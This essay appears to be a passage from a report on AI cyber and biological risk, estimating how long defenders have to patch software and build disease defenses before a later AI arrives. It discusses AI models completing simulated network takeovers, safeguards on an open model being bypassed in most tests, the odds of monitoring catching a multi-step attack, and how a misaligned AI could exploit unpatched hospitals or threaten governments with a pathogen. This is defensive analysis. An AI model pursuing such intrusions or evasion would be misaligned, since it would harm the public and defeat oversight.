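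AISI also ran models in a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them and the networks had no active defenders. It also says the result does not predict whether open models will soon repeat the largest recent jumps in ability.

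Other assessments differed. In June 2026, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had closed the gap and that restricting access could no longer keep these capabilities from attackers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. By October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a hacking-specific Epoch index to place the newer GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind closed models.

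A gap between models that looks small on easy tasks can be wide on hard ones. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that when the testing company Vals had models break into two simulated corporate networks, a restricted OpenAI model met about 81 percent of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model met 73 percent. In the harder scenario, which required crossing from one company's network into another's, they scored 27 and 21 out of 31. AISI and CAISI found a wide gap when they tested another open model, Kimi K3, on building attacks against the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs, as a possible explanation. A model trained this way may pick up common skills more easily than rare ones.

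### A head start that has run out

Defenders have already had one deliberate head start. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without help. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*). Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Anthropic then tested both models on flaws in part of Chrome, and GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). So L was between four and five months for this capability.

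Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has reasons to stress the danger of Z.ai's model, but the release dates do not depend on Anthropic's judgment. Fasano and colleagues also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests.

Defenders used at least some of their head start. A study summarized by Mediafax compared 13 large companies that had access to Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese technology companies that did not. The 13 disclosed about 120 percent more flaws than the comparison predicted. The gain fell to about 40 percent when the comparison group was 26 large companies outside China. Anthropic had chosen the 13 companies. Also, finding a flaw is only the first part of D.

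The effect of the head start is harder to judge. In early October Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who favors open models, wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. A month after GLM-5.3 came out, he could see little public evidence of new harm. A wave of serious vulnerabilities and reported attacks followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He points out that an attacker who finds a flaw must still complete several steps before doing any harm. This supports his view that a short head start need not be disastrous, but it also means that a single quiet month is weak evidence of safety.

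### Why the real head start could be shorter or longer

Theft can make L much shorter than these lags, as in the dated example at the start, and so could a careless laboratory in second place. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the second laboratory had been reckless, defenders would have had a head start of about two weeks, even though open models were months behind.

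The lead in Epoch's scores changed hands four times in less than four months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-5 in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 narrowly passed Gemini 3 Pro in December. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro passed Gemini 3.1 Pro in March. The margins ran from 0.3 to 3.5 points, while the uncertainty range around each score is about 10 points wide, so some of the changes may be noise. Either way, the two companies were too close for a policy to count on one of them staying ahead.

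Defenders can also start late. L begins when they first use a capability, and most defenders had no access to Mythos Preview. A hospital outside the program benefited only indirectly, through its suppliers' fixes. Developers who restrict release have to weigh this delay against the risk of leaks. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a specialised security model to selected customers and planned to widen access over time, as it explains in *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

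Other factors make L longer. An open-weight model with dangerous abilities won't try to take over unless someone trains it badly or gives it goals that go wrong. Restricted release may slow rivals that rely on distillation, because they can't train on the outputs of a model they can't use. Computing power may matter most. A single hacking attempt with DeepSeek cost Vals only two or three dollars, but a late entrant trying to take over might need to run millions of copies for months, and few reckless actors own enough chips for that. Toner therefore thinks export controls on chips are useless for stopping someone with eight of them in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can train the most advanced systems.

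### From today's lags to transformative systems

In Karnofsky's scenario, the leader had a head start of six months to two years, and Yudkowsky's best case was three months to two years. The measured lags of roughly two to seven months are near or below the bottom of both ranges. They might be a poor guide to future lags, because transformative AI would speed up AI research.

AI that speeds up research could lengthen the head start. Suppose a leader starts four months ahead, and its AI then triples the speed of its research for a year while its rival continues at the old pace. The leader makes three years of progress in that year and the rival makes one, so the rival needs another two years and four months to reach the same point. But suppose the rival also triples its speed, perhaps because the methods are public or because it has stolen a capable model. It can then do four months' worth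 of research in about forty days, so the head start shrinks to about forty days.

AI would speed up some parts of hardening more than others. If finding and fixing flaws takes three months and installing the fixes takes nine, D is twelve months. AI that finds and fixes flaws ten times faster only reduces D to 9.3 months. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a similar concern that criminals today can change tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Politics may be slower still. Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes government as moving far more slowly than AI. Fast progress is therefore most dangerous when it speeds up every developer but not installation or government.

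A sudden jump in ability would be a further problem, because defenders would have had no earlier version of it to practise against.

### Proposals to lengthen the head start

Toner supports two ways of lengthening an adaptation buffer. One is limited delay, such as keeping new models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent. The other is better forecasting, including trials that measure how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks. Forecasting does not require rivals to agree, but it does not help with defenses that need the new AI itself, and it would fail if AI capabilities jumped unexpectedly.

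Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower progress to gain "an extra year or two" through coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. In the model used here, adding one year to a six-month head start would cut the exposed share from 71 to 35 percent where h = 12, and adding two would cut it to 18 percent. Where h = 2, six months already protects most systems, so the extra time mainly helps the slower sectors, including much of the infrastructure everyone depends on.

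Whether slowing AI development lengthens the head start depends on who slows down. Suppose a careful leader reaches a capability in March and a reckless rival is due to reach it in September. If both work at half speed from March onward, the rival arrives the following March, and the head start doubles to twelve months. If only the leader slows down, the rival still arrives in September, and the head start stays at six months. It then shrinks for the next capability, which the leader would have reached in July and the rival in January. At half speed, the leader reaches it in November, only two months before the rival.

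A leader might still have good reasons to slow down alone. It would have more time to check that its next system is aligned, and defenders would have more time to deal with one capability before the next arrived. But slowing down would shrink its lead. An agreement among all the leading companies would let them slow down without losing ground to each other, but it wouldn't cover thieves and might not cover a hostile state. It would also need inspectors who can tell whether the members are complying.

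The history of nuclear weapons gives some idea of the effort restriction would take. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that enforcing nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. The controls were somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. The closest equivalent for AI is the supply of advanced chips, but controlling chips becomes less effective at restricting any given capability as the number needed for it falls. This is a strong objection to permanent restriction, but a weaker one to a delay of a year or two, especially for systems that still need enormous data centers.

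## How fast can software and infrastructure be secured?

In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library of encryption code that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model then built an attack that would have let a criminal forge the certificates that websites use to prove who they are, so that a fake bank site, for example, would have looked genuine.

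Many people have to act before a flaw like this stops being dangerous. Someone must find it, confirm it and report it to the library's maintainers. The maintainers then write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and release a new version. Companies that built the library into their own products, such as routers or medical pumps, must update those products' software, and the owners must install the update. wolfSSL's maintainers have released their fix, but it protects only the devices that have received it.

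The optimistic case requires defenders to finish this chain before a late entrant arrives. Software offers the best evidence on whether they can, because defenders have already used AI there at scale.

### Finding and repairing flaws without people

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a two-year competition called the AI Cyber Challenge for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstructed the August 2025 final from its records. Seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 projects drawn from real open-source software. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credit.

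The organizers had planted 63 flaws. A system earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a repair that removed the flaw without breaking the program. Late answers earned half as much.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent), up from 37 and 25 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. They submitted repairs after 45 minutes on average, at about $152 per completed task.

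The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 12 in Java programs, of which the systems repaired 11. The other six were in C, the main language of most operating systems, and the systems repaired none of them.

These totals combine the results of seven systems, so no single system did as well. The organizers had also supplied small test programs that fed input to the relevant code, which gave each system a place to start and a quick way to check whether it had found something. Ordinary software often lacks such programs. Still, the teams kept using their systems after the competition, and by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, Cybersecurity Dive reports. A researcher at Theori, which placed third, said AI could do in hours a security assessment that used to take several people six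 months.

### Why most discovered flaws remain open

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving Mythos Preview to defenders, has made flaws much easier to find. In its first month, about 50 partner organisations found the 10,000 flaws mentioned earlier, all rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

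Anthropic also used its models to search open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of how far those findings have got:

| Stage | Findings by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
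| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. Those reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without outside review. Anthropic says human review is the slowest step in its own process, and that it has confirmed many more flaws than it has had time to report.

The share of reported flaws that have been fixed has risen since June, when the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cited 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws, or 6 percent. Maintainers thus completed about 530 fixes in roughly five months. At that rate, fixing the remaining 4,458 reported flaws would take more than three years, even if Anthropic reported no more. Some of those reports won't need a fix, and maintainers may get faster, so this estimate illustrates the backlog and is not a forecast.

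Each repair is fairly quick once someone starts on it, and in May Anthropic put the average for a high or critical flaw at two weeks. The backlog of unfixed flaws is the larger problem. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design fixes. Companies repairing their own code, which didn't have to persuade outside volunteers to accept each change, moved much faster. Within three weeks of the launch of Claude Security, a scanning product, they had used an ordinary Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws.

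Critics think the program has achieved less than its totals suggest. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, with just 15 added since September. The dashboard's total is 629, partly because it covers more than the ledger. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, also points to 1,654 findings that Anthropic marked as duplicates, and suggests that other people found those flaws while they were waiting in the queue. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that its own program recorded twice, so the duplicates are stronger evidence of poor bookkeeping than of other people finding the same flaws.

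A more serious dispute concerns the quality of the reports. Anthropic's figure of 94 percent confirmed as real includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers will probably never fix. In October 2026, Anthropic began offering maintainers a free scanner that sends them findings without human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that professional testers had checked 97 serious findings from an early version and judged only one invalid. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports worse results from Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl. Of 34 findings he had assessed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor.

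Both results can be right. A program may crash on input that only its trusted owner can supply, which is a real bug but doesn't help an attacker. To tell whether an attacker could use a bug, a reviewer has to know how people use the software and whom they trust, and Anthropic concedes that its reports can get this wrong. Reports that come with a working attack are easier to judge. An engineer at OpenSSL, another encryption library, said such a report is "basically job done" because he can verify it immediately.

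### Released fixes and installed fixes

Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed once the software's maintainers release a repair, but says the repair may not yet be widely installed. Installing a repair can take far longer than all the earlier steps. Jennifer Roberts, an official at the US health research agency that helped run DARPA's competition, told reporters that healthcare takes 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, which reports her figures, does not explain how they were measured.

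If the share of unpatched systems falls by half at regular intervals, as in the earlier model, an average delay of 491 days means a halving time of about eleven months. After a six-month head start, about 69 percent of the affected healthcare systems would still be open to attack, compared with between 5 and 13 percent in the other sectors. Faster repair would hardly help healthcare, because cutting the work on a fix from two weeks to 45 minutes would shorten the 491-day delay by less than 3 percent.

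A released fix can also make systems that haven't installed it less safe, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and find the flaw. According to the Atlantic Council, Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. Researchers usually keep the details of a flaw private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix is ready, so that users have time to update. That delay gives little protection to owners who take more than a year to update.

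Industrial equipment may take even longer to secure. Cybersecurity Dive describes much of the computerized machinery in American industry as old, insecure and poorly maintained. Operators often run customized hardware and software, struggle to test patches on it, and sometimes cannot patch it at all. Testing matters because a bad update to a water plant's controls could stop the water supply. When a device cannot be patched, its owner has to replace it or isolate it from the network, and AI that writes code does little to speed up either job.

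AI can help with testing, however. The systems in DARPA's competition had to check that their repairs worked without breaking anything, and the competition's manager said infrastructure operators were especially interested in this ability. Getting operators to use the systems has been harder. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five infrastructure organisations. Some operators thought their own security staff were good enough, and others wanted the help but could not get permission. Trail of Bits, which came second, did better by working with the US health department on medical devices. It had to build a new system because these devices usually come with only binary code, which is harder for AI to read than source code.

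Anthropic recommends some protections that do not depend on any particular patch, including safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and full records of network activity. A hospital that cannot update a scanner for a year can still keep strangers from reaching it over the internet. But these measures take staff time, and the organisations with the oldest equipment often have the fewest staff to spare. In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji called it an open question how much organisations with fewer resources would benefit from the program.

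### Attacks on networks with nobody watching

If some systems stay open to attack for months or years, it matters what an AI can do with them. The UK's AISI tests this on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks. One is the company network with the 32-step attack, where it also measured how far open models lag.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish that attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Earlier models had completed an average of no more than 16 steps, CyberScoop reports. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder.

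AISI's other range simulates the control system of an industrial cooling tower. The first version of Mythos Preview failed there because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through to reach the industrial equipment. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether AI can attack such equipment. The newer version completed this range too.

Neither range had active defenders or defensive software, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It does conclude that the model can take over at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own.

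Even a small chance of noticing each step could help defenders a lot against an attack with so many steps. Suppose they have a 5 percent chance of noticing each of the 32 steps, independently of the others, and stop the attack as soon as they notice it. The attacker would then succeed only about 19 percent of the time. If the chance of noticing each step rises to 10 percent, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 3.4 percent. Real steps are not independent, since a careful attacker who escapes notice early will probably escape it later. An AI could also attack a thousand such networks and, even at the 3.4 percent rate, expect to take about 34 of them. So monitoring can protect a particular power company quite well, but it is much weaker against an attacker who needs computers and does not care whose they are.

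RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. In RAND's tests, one AI model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made inside a target. A misaligned AI that arrived later could similarly build on an earlier intruder's progress in networks where someone had fixed the original vulnerability but never removed the intruder.

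### Removing whole classes of flaws

Defenders who repair flaws one at a time can't tell when they have finished, because nobody knows how many flaws are left. Mozilla's experience suggests that a stronger model may find hundreds that a weaker one missed, and a misaligned AI that arrives later might be stronger than the models defenders used. Defenders therefore have reason to prefer changes that also protect against flaws they haven't found.

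One such change is to let strangers reach less of the code. Anthropic had Claude examine 25 open-source projects for needlessly exposed code. In OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, it found 4,500 lines of experimental code that anyone could reach before logging in, even though the feature was off by default. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that the next version put about 20 percent of the code out of reach of people who had not logged in. Any undiscovered flaws in that code became much harder to exploit.

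Another way to secure software is to rewrite it in a safer language. Many of the flaws on Anthropic's public list are memory errors, such as writing past the end of the space reserved for some data. In the language C, programmers have to avoid these errors themselves. Rust has strict rules about how programs use memory, and its compiler, which turns code into a working program, rejects code that breaks them. Programmers have long known that moving old software to Rust would remove many flaws, but they have rarely had the time to rewrite a large program that already works.

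*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using AI to translate Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, ran 64 copies of Claude at once to translate 535,496 lines in about two days. Two AI reviews checked each batch of changes for mistakes. None of the code compiled at first, so the models spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors.

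No person could have read a change of more than a million lines. Sumner says he relied on AI reviewers and on Bun's existing tests, which make about a million checks and work whatever language Bun is written in (quoted in Willison, 2026). He also spent most of the 11 days reading the models' output and correcting their instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version since June 17, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. The wider release took longer, and on July 19 Willison found that Bun's latest numbered release was still from May, although a preview of the Rust version was available.

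Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used one of its unreleased models, so this is not an independent test. Bun was also a favorable case, with thorough tests and an author who knew the code. A controller program from the 1990s may have neither. Rust also lets programmers bypass some of its checks in marked sections, so a translation's safety depends on how it uses those sections. Even so, the port suggests that rewriting code may soon be less of an obstacle than testing the result and getting people to install it.

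### Proof instead of testing

Formal verification gives a stronger guarantee than using a safer programming language. It is a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, a precise statement of what the code should do. A proof can show that an electronic lock rejects every wrong code, whereas testing it with a thousand wrong codes shows only that it rejects those thousand.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices). In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues finished a computer-checked proof covering about 8,700 lines of its C code. They wrote an abstract description of what each operation should do, then proved that the code behaves only in ways the description allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, no input can make the kernel write outside its proper memory.

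The proof took roughly 20 person-years, including the time spent building tools for it. At the same rate, verifying a program the size of Bun would take over 1,200 person-years. AI might reduce this a great deal. Proofs suit AI unusually well because a simple program can check them, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. A person still has to read the specification and decide whether it describes what people want.

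That decision can make a proof fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a specification for a chemical plant allows a valve to open only when an authorized operator gives the command. Code that meets it perfectly could still let an operator open two valves whose contents explode when they mix, because the specification doesn't forbid it.

The seL4 proof also assumes that the processor works as its manual describes, so a chip with a design error or a deliberate back door can break the guarantee. The proof does not cover the programs that run on the kernel, although the kernel can stop one compromised program from interfering with the rest. No proof covers the people who operate a system, so an attacker can still persuade an operator to type a harmful command even if the code has no flaws.

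Within those limits, proofs produced by early AI can protect software against later, stronger AI. The LessWrong post *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* argues that weak AI cannot protect people from strong AI, because both sides have to search for weaknesses and defensive AI therefore needs broadly all the abilities of the AI it defends against. But the post names formal verification as a possible exception. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender must make sure there are none, and a proof can rule out a whole category of flaws without anyone listing them. A correct proof from a weaker system would still hold when a stronger one arrived, whereas a patched program may still contain a flaw that the defenders missed and a smarter attacker could find.

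### Buterin's end state and the years before it

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin claims that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favors defense. He accepts that in the short term, a superintelligent bug finder available only to the attacker would find many flaws. But once everyone has such tools, he argues, developers can run them on their code before releasing it, and an attacker with the same tools would find no flaws left.

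He also points to a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, and to sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw in it does less damage. The evidence for the decline is thin, because it comes from a survey that an AI research tool produced, and it assumes top-quality security methods. His argument about shared tools is stronger because it does not depend on the decline continuing.

Buterin expects some flaws to survive. People's intentions are complicated, so code may do what its authors specified and still not do what they wanted. Companies will also spend some of their gains on writing more software instead of making it safer. He thinks neither problem applies to questions as simple and important as whether an attacker can take full control of a machine that keeps people alive. He admits he is more optimistic than most leading security experts. But he argues that if 100 million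 superintelligent AI systems could not write secure code for such machines, superintelligence must be much weaker than *AI 2027* describes.

That is a good argument about new software, and about who wins once everyone has replaced the old software, but it doesn't establish how soon they will replace it. Developers can check new code before release, but the hospital in the 491-day average is running code released years ago. Anthropic similarly expects AI to lead to much safer software in the end, but warns of new risks in the "interim period", when people discover flaws quickly and patch them slowly.

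A late entrant that arrived during this period would probably find browsers, phones and the largest cloud companies well defended, because a few organisations control their software and can update it quickly. Those cloud companies also own most of the chips a misaligned AI would need to run many copies of itself. Targets such as smaller firms, hospitals, utilities and abandoned machines would be much easier to attack. Breaking into them could cause great harm and would give the AI some computing power and places to hide, but would not by itself give it control of the best-defended data centers.

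Hardware could prolong the interim period after the software is ready. Buterin wants manufacturers to make critical chips in a way that lets buyers verify what is inside. He cites IRIS, a project for inspecting hardware, as a starting point. But new chips protect only new equipment, so owners would still have to replace their old machines.

### The case for securing computers first

Years before AI could find software flaws in bulk, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argued in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that people should secure computers before building most other defenses against advanced technology. They had in mind something like a late entrant. Even if the first AGI is perfectly contained, they wrote, knowledge of how to build one will spread, and somebody will release another. In their view, the only limits on that system will be rules enforced by other computers, and those rules will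 fail if it can break into those computers.

They believed that most of the necessary techniques had existed since the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, in which a program can use a file or device only if it holds an unforgeable token for it. A photo viewer with a token for one folder and none for the network could not send the pictures to anyone, even if an attacker took it over. Ordinary operating systems usually give a program much broader access.

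Trillions of dollars' worth of software already depends on less secure foundations, so Peterson and colleagues proposed a "genetic takeover", a term from biology for a new system that grows inside an old one and gradually replaces it. Personal computers replaced many mainframes this way, after first doing jobs that mainframes did not do. Cities similarly prepare for earthquakes by requiring owners to strengthen a building when they next renovate it, instead of demolishing everything at once. Peterson and colleagues listed seL4, which can run an ordinary Linux system on top of it, among the promising projects, but industry had not widely adopted any of them.

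Projects like the Bun port weaken one part of this obstacle, because rebuilding software may now take days instead of years. But gradual replacement would still be slow, just as a building code that applies only to renovations can take decades to reach every house. The defenders' head start may last only months.

Peterson and colleagues did not expect a major attack to speed up progress on security. They predicted that frightened organisations would put even more effort into familiar methods that cannot work, because experts recognise those methods as best practice and the better ones seem experimental. The response to Mythos Preview partly fits this prediction, since most of the reported effort has gone into finding and patching individual flaws, though OpenSSH's changes are a small exception.

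They considered new capability-based software for the electric grid by far the most urgent of their recommendations. They warned that an attack on the American grid could destroy equipment as well as software and leave several states without power for months. Nearly every other defense would suffer too. Laboratories need electricity to make vaccines, and a network of sensors for detecting new diseases is useless if an attacker can switch it off or make it report that nothing is wrong.

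## Can biological defenses be ready in time?

A software fix can be copied to a billion phones for almost nothing, but protection against a new disease requires physical goods, such as vaccine doses, masks and germicidal lamps, and somebody has to make and deliver each one. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, host Rob Wiblin suggested that AI might threaten people more than computers, because an AI that finds a flaw in code can usually fix it, while nobody can rewrite everyone's genes to close a gap in the immune system.

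Vitalik Buterin, his guest, thought that both defenders and attackers could make sudden advances. Much better air cleaning would slow every airborne disease at once. But an attacker might go from altering a known virus to making something entirely new, which existing detectors and vaccines would handle much less well.

Besides killing the people who run the other defenses, a pathogen could give an AI a threat to use against governments.

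### How much protection would be enough?

A disease's reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out if defenses push this number below 1. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin supposes that cleaner air cuts transmission fourfold, that constant testing cuts it threefold because infected people learn at once that they should stay home, and that a general boost to the immune system in the airways cuts it by a factor of 1.5.

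Multiplied together, the three measures cut transmission 18-fold. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has a reproduction number of roughly 12 to 18. If it is 15, the measures lower it to about 0.8, and the outbreak fades.

That result requires every measure to work everywhere. If each measure reaches only half of transmission, cleaner air cuts that half to a quarter of its previous level and leaves the other half unchanged. This leaves 62.5 percent of transmission, a 1.6-fold reduction. By the same calculation, testing gives a 1.5-fold reduction and the immune boost a 1.2-fold reduction. Together, the three measures reduce transmission about 2.9-fold, which leaves the reproduction number near 5.

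| Share of transmission each measure reaches | Combined reduction | Disease starting at 15 | Disease starting at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18x | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 11x | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 75% | 6.1x | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 2.9x | 5.2 | 1.04 |
| 25% | 1.6x | 9.3 | 1.9 |

The original strain of COVID-19 had a reproduction number of about 3, so 50 percent coverage would almost have stopped it. Stopping a disease as contagious as measles takes about 97 percent coverage. A partial rollout could therefore prevent most natural pandemics but still fail against a pathogen designed to spread that easily.

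The table also assumes the measures are independent, so a place with clean air is no more likely than any other to have fast tests. In practice, rich cities would probably get all three measures first. If all three covered the same half of transmission, the combined reduction would be only 1.9-fold, and the reproduction number would stay near 8.

### Cleaning the air

Cleaner air is the largest factor in Buterin's estimate. Ventilation and filters remove germs from a room, and ultraviolet light destroys them. The New York Times' *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (2026) describes how William and Mildred Wells used ultraviolet lamps to protect Philadelphia schoolchildren from a measles epidemic in 1940. Conventional germicidal light can hurt skin and eyes, so installers enclose it or aim it above people's heads. Far-UVC, which has a shorter wavelength, barely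 penetrates skin or eyes, so a lamp can shine on a room full of people, and it works even on germs that nobody has identified.

Buterin's fourfold cut means removing 75 percent of transmission. *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped*, a summary of work by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, gives an estimate that germicidal light can suppress airborne spread by 30 to 75 percent, so the fourfold cut is at the top of that range. At 30 percent, the reduction is only 1.4-fold.

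The results from buildings in normal use are weaker still. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) tested conventional ultraviolet units in four Australian care homes over 110 weeks. The researchers divided each home into two zones and alternated which zone had its units on. Residents caught 227 respiratory infections in the treated periods and 248 in the untreated ones. The infection rate was 9 percent lower with the light on, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second analysis, which they added because the trial ran longer than planned, found a statistically significant reduction of 12 percent.

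If cleaner air cut all transmission by only 12 percent, Buterin's three measures would together reduce transmission about fivefold, and the measles-like disease would still have a reproduction number near 3. But the trial may understate the light's benefit, because the units were only in shared areas such as corridors and dining rooms and could not prevent infections that residents caught in their bedrooms. Shoubridge and colleagues had also planned the trial to detect a halving of infections, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit.

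A Danish trial of far-UVC produced a more dramatic but less believable result. In *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026) compared ten care homes without lamps to one with lamps in its common rooms and another with lamps in both its common rooms and bedrooms. Residents of the home with fewer lamps had 88 percent fewer infections needing hospital treatment. In the home with more lamps, the reduction was 31 percent, but this estimate was so uncertain that the lamps might have had no effect. More light should not protect people less, so Kristensen and colleagues suspect bias or chance. The homes were not assigned at random, and one of the researchers works for the company that made the lamps.

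Better evidence is coming. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a randomized trial in 12 French nursing homes, scheduled to run until April 2026, in which some of the 848 ultraviolet units contain a hidden filter that blocks the light. But *The impact of far-UVC on pathogen reduction in healthcare facility built environments* (2026) found only 14 relevant studies of far-UVC, only two of which followed rooms in normal use over time.

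Deployment is still limited to pilots and research. In October 2026, CHAIR's *Canadian Hospitals Prepare to Test the Final Step in Engineered Infection Prevention* announced letters of intent for hospital-wide trials of conventional ultraviolet units in Winnipeg and British Columbia. The American health research agency ARPA-H has committed up to $156 million over five years to buildings that monitor and clean their own air, according to its *BREATHE research teams kick off efforts to enhance indoor air quality*.

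Proving that far-UVC works has been the slowest step so far. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* explains that no manufacturer wants to pay for large trials, because its competitors would profit from a good result without sharing the cost. *If far-UV is so great, why isn't it everywhere* points out that buyers want a cost-benefit analysis, which nobody can produce without those trials. Also, few companies sell a lamp that customers can simply order.

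Early aligned AI could help design and analyze trials, but researchers would still have to wait to see who gets infected. Manufacturers would then have to make enough lamps. The better-equipped Danish home used 96 lamps for 89 residents, so a country of 70 million people might need tens of millions for its homes alone. The researchers also found that a few of their lamps had been unplugged.

### Masks, early warning, screening and vaccines

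Good respirators protect people from the first day of an outbreak, provided they already have them. Longterm Wiki's *Blueprint Biosecurity* quotes a 2024 report by that nonprofit, which found that manufacturers could not make enough high-quality respirators for a future pandemic. The report proposes stockpiles and reusable models. Ten million essential workers using one disposable mask per working day would need 1.3 billion masks in six months, but only ten million reusable respirators, plus spare filters. The slowest step is making and storing the respirators before the attack, which governments can start doing early in Toner's adaptation buffer.

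Early warning depends on reading the genetic material in sewage or in samples from travelers. The PCR tests familiar from COVID-19 copy a sequence that the laboratory already knows, so they cannot find an unknown virus. Broader sequencing reads everything in the sample and can detect something new that is becoming more common, but far fewer sites use it than test for known viruses. Acting early enough on the results is the hard part. If infections double every four days and officials take 12 days to confirm an alarm, the outbreak grows eightfold in that time.

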